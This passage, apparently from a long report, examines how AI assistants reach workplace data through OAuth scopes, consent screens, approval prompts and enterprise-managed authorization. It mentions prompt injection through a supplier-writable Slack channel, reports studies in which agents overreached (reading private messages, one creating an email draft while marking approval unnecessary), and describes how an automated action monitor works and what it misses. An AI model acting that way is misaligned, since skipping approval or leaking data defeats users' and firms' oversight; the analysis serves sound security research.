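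Someone also has to fill in "supplier-channel" before the search, and an employee who already knew where to look might not need the assistant. Proposals for task-scoped permission try to avoid this problem by deriving the limits from the request itself.

### Reading and sending with one token

Slack's MCP server accepts reading and sending scopes on the same user token. Sending requires `chat:write`, which works for any type of conversation.

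With only reading scopes, the assistant can repeat the director's remark about the bid in its chat with the employee, but it can't post the remark in Slack. With only `chat:write`, it can post something false or embarrassing in the employee's name, but it has no access to Slack messages it could leak. With both, it can copy text from one Slack conversation into another.

Leaving direct messages aside, the employee can read 302 channels (the 300 public ones, the deal channel and the supplier channel) and belongs to 42 of them. If the assistant can post in those 42, it has 42 × 301 = 12,642 routes for carrying information from one channel to another. Nearly all are harmless, and some are the reason for having an assistant, such as passing an engineer's question to the supplier. But the firm could lose its negotiating position if the assistant carried information from the deal channel to the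 supplier channel. Slack's scopes can't block that route while leaving the others open.

This could happen without an attacker. If the employee asks the assistant to tell the supplier why the firm needs a definite date, a model that has just read the director's remark might well use it. An attacker could also attempt it through prompt injection, since the supplier's staff can write in a channel that the assistant reads.

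Leaving out `chat:write` closes these routes within Slack, and the employee can still paste an answer by hand. But leaving it out doesn't help if the assistant has another way to send messages. Google's MCP server for Gmail requests permission to read and compose mail, and its server for Chat requests permission to read and create messages. An assistant connected to Slack for reading and to Google Chat for posting has the same combination of permissions, split across two tokens. Neither platform can detect this from the scopes it issued. Google's three classes don't capture it either, because they rate each scope separately. The scope for reading Chat messages is restricted, while the one for creating them is not.

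Google has added a check that doesn't depend on scopes. Its MCP servers can prompt a person to approve sensitive actions, such as sending an email, sharing a file or accessing shared data. This suits such actions better than a scope does because the person can judge the particular email or file, but it works only if the person reads the request. AI applications that can't display these requests get a reduced set of tools and results.

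### Oversharing

The overlap rule prevents the assistant from opening anything the employee couldn't open. But the assistant can still open material that the employee has access to and might never have found. Oversharing means people have access to more than they need, or more than anyone intended, often without knowing it.

Someone in the manufacturer's personnel department might have posted a salary list two years ago in a public channel about an office move. All 400 staff could open it, but perhaps ten noticed. If the purchasing employee now asks the assistant what buyers at the firm earn, and the token includes the file scopes, the assistant may find the list and answer within seconds.

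The employee could also have found the document with Slack's keyword search, if they had thought to look and had guessed the right words. An assistant makes both less necessary. A keyword search for "revenue" won't find a message about "profit", but Slack's semantic search, available on some paid plans, finds messages on the same topic even if they use different words. Slack switches to semantic search when the query is phrased as a question, which is how people tend to address an assistant. The model can also try several queries and combine the results. Together, a complaint about drawings for an unfamiliar product, a few travel plans and a job advertisement might reveal a deal that no single message mentions.

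The platforms' documentation shows that assistants can search channels their users never joined, but it doesn't measure how often those searches return something its author meant for fewer people.

People often reply that the file permissions are at fault. Microsoft's example supports this, since Tom's app can read a file only if Tom owns it, has a role that covers it, or had it shared with him directly or through a group. On this view, the mistake was posting the salary document, and the assistant only revealed it. Disconnecting the assistant would leave the document open to anyone who used Slack's search box or stole an employee's password.

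The reply is right about a misplaced document, which the firm should remove whether or not it uses an assistant. The reply is weaker for the 300 channels as a whole. Companies keep channels public so that colleagues can find things and help one another, and closing them would make everyday work harder. Few firms will reread years of messages before connecting an assistant. And when the model pieces together an answer from harmless messages, there may be no faulty permission to correct.

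The reply also depends on the assumption that the assistant should have the same access as the person. The overlap rule doesn't require this, because a firm can make S much smaller than U. With Microsoft's Selected scopes, it could give the assistant access to one site and leave everyone's own access unchanged while it cleaned up the rest. The manufacturer can't do this for its public channels with Slack's search scopes.

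## Consent by the individual user, and consent fatigue

A scope takes effect when somebody accepts it. At the manufacturer, the purchasing employee looked at Slack's consent screen for a few seconds and clicked to accept. OAuth treats that click as permission without checking the conditions that determine whether it should count.

### When a click counts as permission

People generally accept a "yes" as permission if the person understood the request, could have refused it, and had the right to grant it. A patient who signs a form in a language they can't read hasn't agreed to the operation, and a tenant can't agree to sell the landlord's house.

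The employee probably understands that an assistant will be able to search Slack, but not how much of Slack it can search. The tools on Slack's MCP server together use 30 scopes and let an assistant read a channel's complete history, schedule messages and list a channel's members. On its help page for ordinary users, Slack describes all this as access to "your Slack content". An employee could reasonably take that to mean their own messages and channels, not the 260 public channels they never joined.

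Better wording would help only partly, because the model chooses its searches after the employee has agreed. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) consider permission at installation insufficient for agents for this reason. Even an employee who knew what every scope meant couldn't foresee that a question about pump housings would bring up a director's remark about a bid.

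An employee could also authorize the assistant for the wrong workspace. The assistant can specify a workspace in its request, but Slack's *Installing via OAuth authorization code flow* describes that as a hint. If the employee is signed in to a customer's workspace and not to the firm's, Slack ignores the hint without an error and offers the customer's workspace. Slack therefore advises developers to check afterwards which workspace the app was installed in.

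Refusing a single permission has become easier. Hernandez (2026), writing from inside Slack in *Give users the power to choose*, says consent there was historically "all or nothing", so people who disliked one permission had to give up the whole app. Slack's *Optional scopes have landed* (2026) announced on 16 March that developers can now mark some scopes as optional. An administrator chooses which of those to offer, and the user ticks the ones to grant. If the assistant's maker has marked its direct-message scopes as optional, the purchasing employee can leave them out and still connect.

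The developer decides which scopes are optional, though, and Slack itself requires the public-channel scope for search. Access is also easier to add than to remove. When a user goes through the consent screen again, Slack adds the new scopes to the old ones, and the only way to remove one is to revoke the whole token and start again. A consent screen also can't help an employee whose manager expects everyone to use the assistant.

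The weakest point in the employee's consent is whether they have the right to share the data. Slack checks whether the employee can open a message, not whether they may pass it to another company. The employee can read the deal channel, but presumably couldn't forward the director's remark to an outside company without getting into trouble. Even a direct message to the employee was written by someone else. The employee's click is good evidence that they want to use the assistant, but only the employer can authorize sharing its data.

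### Connecting once and approving each action

The connection screen appears once. After that, an assistant may also prompt the user for approval each time it searches, reads or posts. Slack designs the connection screen, while the assistant's maker designs the later prompts and can change or remove them without asking Slack.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested the permission prompts of five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked users to approve every action that had a permission attached, and they could not approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no approval settings and opened Gmail without asking. The Claude chatbot let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Even with "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without a prompt, and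 its request carried a tag marking approval as unnecessary. Michael and Roesner concluded that a model had sometimes decided for the user without telling them.

In an October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace approval of each action as the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators get notice before the default changes for their accounts.

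Users consent on the connection screen before there is anything definite to judge. Action prompts appear once there is, but a broad request could produce dozens of them.

### How people respond to the prompts

Consent fatigue is the habit of approving requests without reading them because there are so many. Researchers observed it on phones and websites long before AI agents. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) reported that 17% of participants paid attention to the permission list when installing a phone app, and that 3% of survey respondents could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) found that removing the refusal button from the first page of a cookie notice raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Studies of security warnings also found that people pay less attention to them after repeated exposure.

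Much of the newer evidence concerns programmers, because coding agents constantly ask for permission. For *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) questioned 16 people before testing ConLeash, their system for managing approvals. Only three read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts. The sample is very small, and the researchers recruited it through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn.

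Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so the true level of care is probably lower. One interviewee called manual approval "exhausting", and another said there was no way to go through all the requests.

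Nearly all of those programmers (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 76.6% looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This rule of thumb makes sense for code, where a bad edit does damage and reading a file usually doesn't. It would serve the purchasing employee badly, because reading is the main risk with a company's messages. The programmers seem to recognize this when asked about specific kinds of data, since 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information.

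Bad approvals appear in accounts of real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, some of them confirmed incidents and others demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. The user's review was a factor in 105 of these reports. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt hadn't given enough information to judge the action; some reports fall into both groups. Because people tend to report problems and not uneventful sessions, these counts don't measure how often approval fails.

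*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the study closest to workspace data. It excluded people who work in software and had 113 participants supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went too far, for example by reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was traveling. The 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of the seven overreaching actions, even though each prompt described the action in plain language and the whole simulated day took them less than three minutes. Twelve of the 34 let the assistant read private messages that no task called for.

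### What a high approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of permission prompts. The company's August 2026 article puts the figure at 97%. Both articles cite these high rates as a sign that people have stopped reading the prompts.

On its own, the figure shows very little. Suppose a fraction *p* of requests are ones the user should refuse, and that the user approves a fraction *a* of the good requests and *b* of the bad ones. Then:

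approval rate = (1 − p) × a + p × b

A user with excellent judgment could still approve 97% of requests. If one request in a hundred is bad, a perfectly careful user approves 99%, only one percentage point less than a user who never reads anything and approves them all. Anthropic concedes that most of what a coding agent asks to do is routine, and the same is true of an assistant that asks to search Slack for a delivery date.

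Anthropic's other usage data point more towards fatigue. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, against 3% of individual permission requests. So they do push back when they have something worth judging, although plans may also be wrong more often. By June 2026, 62% of users had also turned off at least some prompts, either by using the mode that skips permission checks or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, which run directly on the user's machine.

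Measuring *b* directly settles the matter, and Anthropic did so with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is strong evidence of inattention, with some reservations. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. And the people who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start, in which case fatigue doesn't explain all of the fall from 17% to 5%.

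Yan's participants refused about 60% of the bad requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. They also allowed 94.1% of the required actions, so they weren't refusing indiscriminately. The two studies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the likely reasons are that Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts and that each described a consequence anyone would recognize, whereas a programmer halfway through a long session sees one more line of code. Fatigue seems to be real, but it depends heavily on how many prompts people get and whether they can understand them.

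A workspace prompt such as "Search messages for pump housings delivery" is easy to read but omits the important detail that the search includes the deal channel. An employee could read the prompt carefully and still not know this.

### Asking less often

**Undo.** An agent can skip some permission prompts if its mistakes can be undone. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them together at the end. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. An assistant can do something similar in Slack by drafting a message for the employee to send. Undo doesn't help with reading, because it can't take back the director's remark once the assistant's maker has seen it.

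**Reusing earlier decisions.** The trouble with "Always Allow" is that it usually covers a whole tool. Someone who allows a file search in one folder has also allowed it everywhere else. ConLeash attaches a boundary to each approval instead, with four parts: where the data comes from, where the result goes, how sensitive the data is, and what the action does. Li and colleagues write the boundary of a new call as φ and that of an earlier approval as φ′. The call goes ahead without a prompt if

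φ ⊑ φ′

which means that φ is no broader than φ′ in any of the four parts. Otherwise ConLeash asks, and the answer becomes a new boundary.

Suppose the employee allows the assistant to read the supplier channel and show the results in their chat. The assistant can then read another thread in that channel without a new prompt. It needs a new prompt to open the deal channel, because the data comes from a different place, and to post a reply, because it would be sending instead of reading. This approach works well when each call names one channel. A search across the whole workspace covers so much that approving it once would remove the need for almost all later prompts.

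Li and colleagues replayed 50 working sessions from six developers, in which the agents had gone beyond an earlier approval 291 times. ConLeash caught 278 of these cases, and a tool-wide "Always Allow" caught none. In the experiment with 16 people, participants chose "Always Allow" for 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts, but the "Always Allow" option in ConLeash always had limits. ConLeash also let 41.9% of calls through without prompting the user.

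ConLeash depends on a language model to work out each call's boundary, which took 4.69 seconds per call in the tests. It then checks the result against fixed rules, but this check is reliable only if the model described the call correctly.

Wu and colleagues go further and predict decisions the user hasn't made. They gave 205 people scenarios about sharing data with an assistant, then trained a system on each person's earlier answers and on those of similar people. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 94.4% of those it predicted with high confidence. Without any earlier answers from a person, accuracy was 66.9%, and a few answers improved that considerably. The scenarios covered personal matters such as health and finance. Decisions about sharing colleagues' messages might be harder to predict, because the right answer depends on the firm's interests as well as the user's preferences.

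Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. This is a weakness of both reuse and prediction, because a system that learns from approvals given out of fatigue will reproduce them faster. Wu and colleagues avoided the problem by collecting answers from people who were paying attention to the question, which a deployed assistant couldn't count on. ConLeash partly avoids it too, because the user chooses how far an approval should extend.

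A user could also set standing rules in advance. One group in Yan's experiment set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. A second group left the decision to a model, which let some actions through and passed the rest to the user. The third group approved everything by hand.

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Total time spent deciding | Overreach blocked |
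|---|---|---|---|
| User, for every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| Model first, then user | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| User's own rules, then user | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% |

The rules gave the worst protection, mostly because people hardly used them to decide anything in advance. Of 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which sent the decision back to the user during the day. Users in this group then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were prompted about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, users had approved 133 by hand.

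That approval rate partly reflects who received the prompts. Ten of the 35 people had chosen "never" for private information, so the prompts about private messages went only to the more permissive ones, and 17 of those 23 approved. But across the whole group, the assistant still read private messages for 19 of 35 people (54%), compared with 35% of those who approved every action by hand. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's data can't show that, and assignment wasn't fully random, because late recruits all went into the rules group. After correction for multiple comparisons, the gap between rules and full manual approval remained statistically significant, but the gap between rules and the model did not.

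Explicit prohibitions may work better. Li and colleagues had participants write them in ordinary language, such as never sending a certain tax form to anyone, and ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of 48. The three it failed to enforce were vague, such as "don't touch my photos". The purchasing employee could benefit from a rule like "never post anything from the deal channel elsewhere", but would have to think of it beforehand.

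Anthropic's automated check uses a separate model to decide whether an agent's proposed action can go ahead. The model sees the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return, so neither can be used to persuade it. A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reasons about those. If an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After repeated blocks, the system involves the user again.

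In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the tester had approved and missed six that the tester had refused. On Anthropic's earlier and harder test set, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, it missed 17%. In the cases it missed, it usually recognized the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. A user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the model treated this as consent to an action the user had never mentioned. Anthropic warned at the time that the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

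When Li and colleagues ran the same check on their 50 sessions, it caught six of the 291 boundary crossings, or about 2%. This rate and the 89% measure different things. Anthropic built the check to stop actions that are dangerous in themselves, while Li and colleagues counted any action outside what the user had approved, such as deleting a folder in a different project. Most of the actions they counted looked harmless.

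The assistant's search of the deal channel belongs with those. Reading a Slack message isn't destructive, and the employee did ask a question that the search might answer. Anthropic has since added rules about where sensitive information may go, but its published results are all for coding. A model that catches nine out of ten dangerous commands may therefore do little to stop an assistant from reading too much.

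Another limit is that asking the user at the right time doesn't help much if the user approves the overreach anyway. In Yan's experiment, the model correctly passed all seven kinds of overreach to users, who approved them 46.1% of the time.

The manufacturer would probably do best to control read access with scopes and fixed rules, and ask the employee to approve only the few actions that send information somewhere new. The employee would then see a handful of requests a week and might read them.

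### Consent phishing

In consent phishing, an attacker tricks a user into approving a malicious application, such as one posing as an AI assistant. The user signs in properly and approves the request on the platform's real consent screen, which gives the attacker a valid token. A strong password and a second sign-in factor therefore don't prevent the attack.

In May 2017, an app named "Google Docs" spread through Gmail. People received what looked like an invitation from someone they knew, and the app then asked for access to their email and contacts. If they agreed, the same invitation went to their contacts. Google had no check to stop an outside developer from using the name of its own product. It shut the campaign down in about an hour and said the campaign had reached fewer than 0.1% of Gmail users and exposed only contact information. Google then tightened its rules on app names and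 its review of new apps.

In June 2025, Google's threat researchers disclosed a campaign in which callers posing as IT support persuaded employees at a number of companies to approve a doctored version of a data-export tool for Salesforce, the customer-records company that owns Slack. The attackers took customer records in bulk and used them for extortion. Google later said that one of its own Salesforce databases was affected. No organizational check stopped an ordinary employee from authorizing an app that no administrator had installed. Salesforce restricted this a few months later.

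Both campaigns exploited gaps like those in the employee's Slack screen. The victims didn't understand who was requesting access, and in the Salesforce case they gave away records that belonged to their employers. AI assistants may make this kind of deception easier, because staff now expect new tools to request broad access to their messages and files. Reading the screen more carefully would have helped little in 2017, because it showed the app's name as "Google Docs". A company can protect its staff better by having an administrator decide which applications they may approve.

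## Approval by the organization

The messages in the deal channel belong to the manufacturer, so the decision to share them depends on matters the purchasing employee may know nothing about. The manufacturer may have promised a supplier or bidder to keep their information confidential, in a contract the employee has never seen. It also needs to know how long the assistant's maker keeps the text and whether the maker trains models on it. An employee can't settle these matters on a consent screen, so the manufacturer has good reason to give the decision to an administrator.

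The administrator can permit an application and let each employee choose whether to connect it, as in Slack's ordinary process. The administrator can instead consent for everyone, so employees don't have to approve anything. Microsoft offers this for its own platform, and a stable extension to MCP has offered it across several platforms since June 2026.

### Slack's request queue

Slack's *Admin approval for apps with MCP servers* explains that a workspace can let members install apps directly or require an administrator's approval. If members can install apps directly, the employee reads the consent screen and clicks "Install". If the workspace requires approval, the app goes into a queue, where an administrator sees every scope it requests and approves or restricts the app.

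The list of scopes is useful to someone who knows what to look for. The manufacturer's administrator might notice that an assistant requests both `chat:write` and private-channel search, which together would let it copy text from the deal channel to the supplier channel. The administrator can also limit who may use an app.

Some apps include their own MCP servers, which Slackbot can use to fetch information from outside Slack. The approval screen lists these servers, and the administrator allows or denies each one. A project-management app might include one server for tasks and another for billing, and the firm could allow only the one for tasks. If the developer later adds a server on a different domain, the app needs new approval, so the developer can't use an old approval to connect the workspace to another company. The rule depends on the domain, though, so it wouldn't catch a change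 in what an approved server does.

These server-by-server choices cover requests sent from Slack. For an outside assistant that reads Slack, the administrator decides on the app and its scopes.

After the administrator approves an app that can request the private-channel scope, the purchasing employee still has to sign in and grant that scope before the assistant can read private content. The administrator can keep the assistant out of the deal channel by restricting the app, and the employee can do so by not connecting it.

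### What Microsoft 365 users can no longer approve

Until the summer of 2025, Microsoft's default settings let an employee give an outside application access to all the files the employee could open. Microsoft has since moved 36 permissions out of employees' hands in three rounds. Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions* lists them with their dates:

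| From | Data | Permissions that now need an administrator |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Files and sites | 4 |
| November 2025 | Mail, calendars, Teams chats and meetings | 24 |
| June 2026 | Contacts, people and tasks | 8 |

Microsoft said it made the change for files because employees' consent could lead to "overexposure" of an organization's content. An outside assistant needs much of the access listed in the table. For example, Claude's Microsoft 365 connector reads Outlook, SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams with delegated permissions, so under the new defaults an administrator generally has to approve it first.

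The new defaults have large gaps. They apply only to organizations that let Microsoft manage their consent settings. Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies* describes this arrangement as the default for new customers. An organization with its own policy keeps that policy, whether it is stricter or looser than the new defaults. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Block Users Granting Third-Party App Access to User Sites* (2025) gives the example of an organization that had already limited its users to low-impact permissions, such as reading their own profile. Even under the new defaults, employees can still connect several popular mail programs, including Apple Mail and Thunderbird.

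The most important gap is that the approval requirement doesn't apply to existing connections. In *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025), Microsoft told administrators that people who had already consented to an app could keep using it, and Microsoft (2026) repeated this for contacts and tasks. If an employee connected an assistant to company mail in September 2025, the assistant can still read that mail unless someone has withdrawn the grant, while a colleague who wants the same assistant today has to request approval.

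An employee can request approval from the consent screen only if the organization has switched on the admin consent workflow. Microsoft explains that the request then goes to a list that chosen reviewers can see. Any reviewer can deny it, but only someone whose role covers the requested permissions can approve it. The employee receives an email with the outcome, or a notice that the request has expired.

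An approval can cover the whole organization. Microsoft calls this "a sensitive operation", because it may give the app's publisher access to a large part of the organization's data. With delegated permissions, the assistant still can't read anything for an employee that the employee can't read, but all 400 employees can use it without consenting individually.

When a reviewer approves a request, the workflow's audit entry doesn't identify the reviewer or the application. An investigator at the manufacturer would therefore need another source to find out who had approved an assistant.

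### Google Workspace: open until someone restricts it

Google's default is closer to Microsoft's old one. According to Google, employees can sign in to any outside app that the administrator hasn't configured, and the app can request any Google data that the organization hasn't restricted. The administrator can limit unconfigured apps to a name, email address and profile picture, or give them no data.

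For a particular app, the administrator has four settings:

- **Trusted:** the app can reach all Google Workspace services, including restricted ones.
- **Specific Google data:** the app can request only the scopes that the administrator lists.
- **Limited:** the app can reach only unrestricted services.
- **Blocked:** the app can't reach any Google data.

For an outside assistant, the "Specific Google data" setting is probably the most useful, because the administrator can allow some scopes without trusting the app with everything. The manufacturer could allow the per-file Drive scope and leave out `drive.readonly`, which lets an app read the whole drive. Google also lets administrators restrict only the high-risk scopes for Gmail, Drive and Chat, which include `drive.readonly` and the scopes for reading Gmail and Chat messages.

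Google treats old connections more strictly than Microsoft does. If an administrator restricts a service, apps that the administrator hasn't trusted stop working and Google revokes their tokens. This closes forgotten connections, but it could also break a tool that a whole department relies on. An administrator would therefore benefit from first checking Google's list of apps that have already accessed company data, which shows how many people use each app and which services it requests.

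Devicebase's *Approval workflow for enterprise users to request access to unconfigured apps* (2025) reported that since August 2025, employees at ordinary companies have also been able to request a review when Google blocks an unconfigured app. An administrator has to turn this feature on. The administrator's decision applies to everyone in the same organizational unit, so approving one buyer's request can open an app to the whole purchasing department.

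Google lets an administrator trust all "internal" apps, meaning those the organization develops, and give them access to restricted services. Internal apps can include the client that a customer creates to connect Claude to Drive. If the manufacturer has turned this setting on, it may have trusted a connection to Anthropic's servers without reviewing it separately.

### Enterprise-Managed Authorization, step by step

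Even after an administrator approves an assistant for eight services, each employee normally has to sign in to each service and accept. Enterprise-Managed Authorization (EMA), an extension to MCP, removes these separate sign-ins. It builds on Cross App Access, in which a company's identity provider decides whether one application may reach another. Okta's *Cross App Access extends MCP to bring enterprise-grade security* (2025) announced the inclusion of Cross App Access in MCP in November 2025. The identity provider records its decision in a signed document called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG).

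For the purchasing employee and Slack, the process would go like this:

1. **Sign-in.** The employee signs in to the assistant through the firm's identity provider, which gives the assistant a signed statement of who the employee is.
2. **Policy check.** The assistant sends this statement back to the identity provider and asks for access to Slack. The identity provider checks the employee's groups and role, along with any other conditions the administrator has set. If the policy doesn't allow the connection, the process ends here.
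3. **Signed assertion.** If the policy allows it, the identity provider issues an ID-JAG addressed to Slack's authorization server.
4. **Exchange.** The assistant presents the ID-JAG to that server, which checks it and issues an ordinary access token.
5. **Use.** The assistant sends the access token with its requests to Slack's MCP server.

The employee has signed in once and hasn't seen a Slack consent screen. The same sign-in can work for every other service the administrator has approved.

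An ID-JAG for this connection might contain the following:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://pumps.idp.example",
  "sub": "U0417",
  "aud": "https://login.platform.example",
  "client_id": "assistant-7f31",
  "scope": "search.public",
  "iat": 1796461200,
  "exp": 1796461500
}
```

The "client_id" claim gives the assistant's identifier on the platform, and the last two claims give the times of issue and expiry, here five minutes apart. The example in the IETF draft, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), lasts 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes. The ID-JAG itself doesn't give access to any data, so it needs to last only long enough for the exchange.

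The platform can still refuse or limit access that the identity provider has approved. Atlassian checks that the assertion was signed by the customer's identity provider, that it is meant for Atlassian, and that it names the client presenting it. Atlassian then matches the employee to an Atlassian account and decides what token to issue, which may carry narrower scopes than the assistant requested. WorkOS's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA and your MCP server needs a new grant* (2026) stresses that a platform must keep a separate list of trusted identity providers for each customer. Without separate lists, an assertion properly signed by another company's identity provider might give access to the manufacturer's data.

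### Who supports it

The extension became stable before the standard it builds on did. Parecki and colleagues' May 2026 version of that standard was still a working draft, and support at the end of 2026 is patchy.

Claude is further along than the other assistants. Anthropic released the feature to all Team and Enterprise customers on 24 August 2026, for Claude chat, Claude Code and its work agent Cowork. WorkOS reports that Visual Studio Code added a preview in June. Anthropic lists ten services that can connect to Claude this way: Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Datadog, Figma, Granola, Linear, Notion, Slack and Supabase. The list does not include Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace.

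Okta is the only identity provider that works with Claude's version. The Model Context Protocol maintainers' announcement names Microsoft among the adopters, but a company may not be able to use Microsoft's identity provider, Entra ID, for every connection. *Add Microsoft Entra ID Supportability for Enterprise Managed Authentication (XAA)*, a request in Atlassian's public issue tracker, notes that nobody had formally tested Entra with Atlassian's MCP server. Keycloak, a free alternative, has an experimental version. Tabata and Obuchi (2026), who contribute to Keycloak, report in *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* that the project advises against using this version in production.

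For Slack, the manufacturer would also need the Enterprise+ subscription. Slack requires someone with high-level access to each of Slack, Okta and Claude, though in a firm of 400 one person may have all three.

### 3,200 consents or eight decisions

Suppose the manufacturer connects the assistant to eight services and all 400 employees use every one of them:

400 employees × 8 services = 3,200 individual consents

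With EMA, the administrator makes eight decisions and the employees make none. The 3,200 is an upper limit because few machinists need the design software. If each person used three services on average, the figure would be 1,200.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the old method, which also required the eight central decisions. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* explains that administrators previously had to enable each connector before employees could authorize it. Under EMA, administrators still enable each connector, but employees no longer have to authorize it themselves.

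Centralizing approval also saves only a modest amount of time, and for most firms control is the stronger reason to do it. At half a minute per consent, 3,200 consents take about 27 hours across the firm, but only four minutes per employee. The time saved may matter more to companies with many new employees. Ramp, a financial software company with 2,000 employees on the system, used to put new hires through a queue of separate approvals and now has their connectors ready on the first day.

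### What the firm gains

When employees consent individually, two buyers with the same job can give the assistant different access, depending on which boxes they tick. An administrator can now make access consistent by choosing the scopes for each connector and narrowing them for particular roles. For the purchasing team, the assistant might be able to search Slack but not post, while the finance team might get no Slack connection.

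Parecki and colleagues point out that an ordinary OAuth connection between two applications is invisible to the identity provider. With EMA, the identity provider takes part in every connection and can log it, so the administrator can see in one place who has connected which services, without checking eight consoles. The log won't show what the assistant searched for.

**Quick removal of leavers.** If 40 people leave the manufacturer in a year, 320 grants could remain across eight systems. With EMA, the administrator removes each person once, at the identity provider. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes the effect as immediate, but according to Anthropic's help page, an open session continues until its access token expires or someone revokes it. With a one-hour token, a former employee's assistant could keep reading for up to an hour.

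The firm's platforms can shorten that period by issuing tokens that last, for example, five minutes. Employees wouldn't have to sign in every five minutes, because the assistant can obtain a new ID-JAG without involving them.

**Separation of work and personal accounts.** On an ordinary sign-in screen, an employee may connect a private account to a work assistant by mistake. EMA takes the account from the work sign-in, so the employee doesn't choose one. But the administrator still has to block two other ways of connecting a personal account. Claude can fall back to individual sign-in when managed sign-in fails, unless the administrator requires the identity provider for that connector. Employees can also add personal connectors to services that the firm hasn't set up.

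### What central approval can get wrong

An administrator's mistaken approval affects every employee. Suppose an assistant's maker can't be trusted with company data, and each employee would wrongly accept its request one time in ten. If employees decide for themselves, about 40 of the 400 would connect it. If an equally careless administrator decides for them, there is a one-in-ten chance that all 400 accounts are connected. The average is 40 accounts in both cases, but with central approval the outcome depends on a single decision.

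For the 300 public channels, however, the number of connected accounts hardly matters, because one employee's token is enough to search them all. Suppose the employees are far more careful and each would err only one time in a hundred. If all 400 receive the request and decide independently, the chance that at least one of them accepts is:

1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

An administrator who errs one time in ten protects the public channels much better than 400 careful employees do. The comparison is less favorable to the administrator for direct messages, because one careless employee exposes only their own conversations, while a careless administrator can expose everyone's. This is a good argument for central approval of shared data, but a weaker one for letting the administrator alone decide about private conversations.

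EMA also removes a safeguard for private content. If the administrator includes the private scopes in a managed connection, the assistant can search the deal channel without the employee's agreement. The firm could avoid this by leaving direct messages and private channels out of the scopes it provisions, but the assistant would then be less useful.

Employees may not know about the connection. Atlassian considers the nicest thing about EMA to be that "users barely notice it". This is convenient for someone looking for a project plan, but an employee who doesn't know that the assistant can search direct messages has no reason to word a question narrowly, or to wonder where an unexpected detail in the answer came from. The studies of fatigue suggest that consent screens are a poor way to inform people, but they at least show that a connection exists. A firm that removes them should probably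 find another way to tell its staff what it has connected.

The last objection is that EMA controls connections but not what happens through them. InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* notes that the identity provider doesn't inspect traffic after the platform issues the token. The identity provider can allow the purchasing employee's assistant to search Slack, but it can't distinguish a search for a delivery date from a search for colleagues' salaries.

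Rebholz makes a similar complaint in *Anthropic Enterprise-Managed Auth*. Rebholz recommends switching EMA on but warns of a "false sense of security", because in June Claude's administrators could only set a connector's tool permissions for all its users at once. Rebholz's company sells software to fill this gap. Anthropic has since let administrators narrow a managed connection's scopes by role, which answers part of the criticism. The rest remains unanswered in EMA, since a role with permission to post can still be used to post the wrong thing.

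These objections are reasons for the firm to provision narrow scopes, start with one team, and require a separate check for the riskiest actions. They don't justify going back to 3,200 separate clicks, since employees who clicked "accept" on a Slack screen didn't control individual actions either, and most of them knew less than an administrator about the outside company.

### The administrator's workload

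Central approval moves the work to a few people, who can also become tired. If each of the manufacturer's 400 employees requests one new application a year, its administrator has about eight requests to review each week. Each review takes longer than an employee's click, because the administrator has to understand the scopes, research the application's maker and perhaps read a contract.

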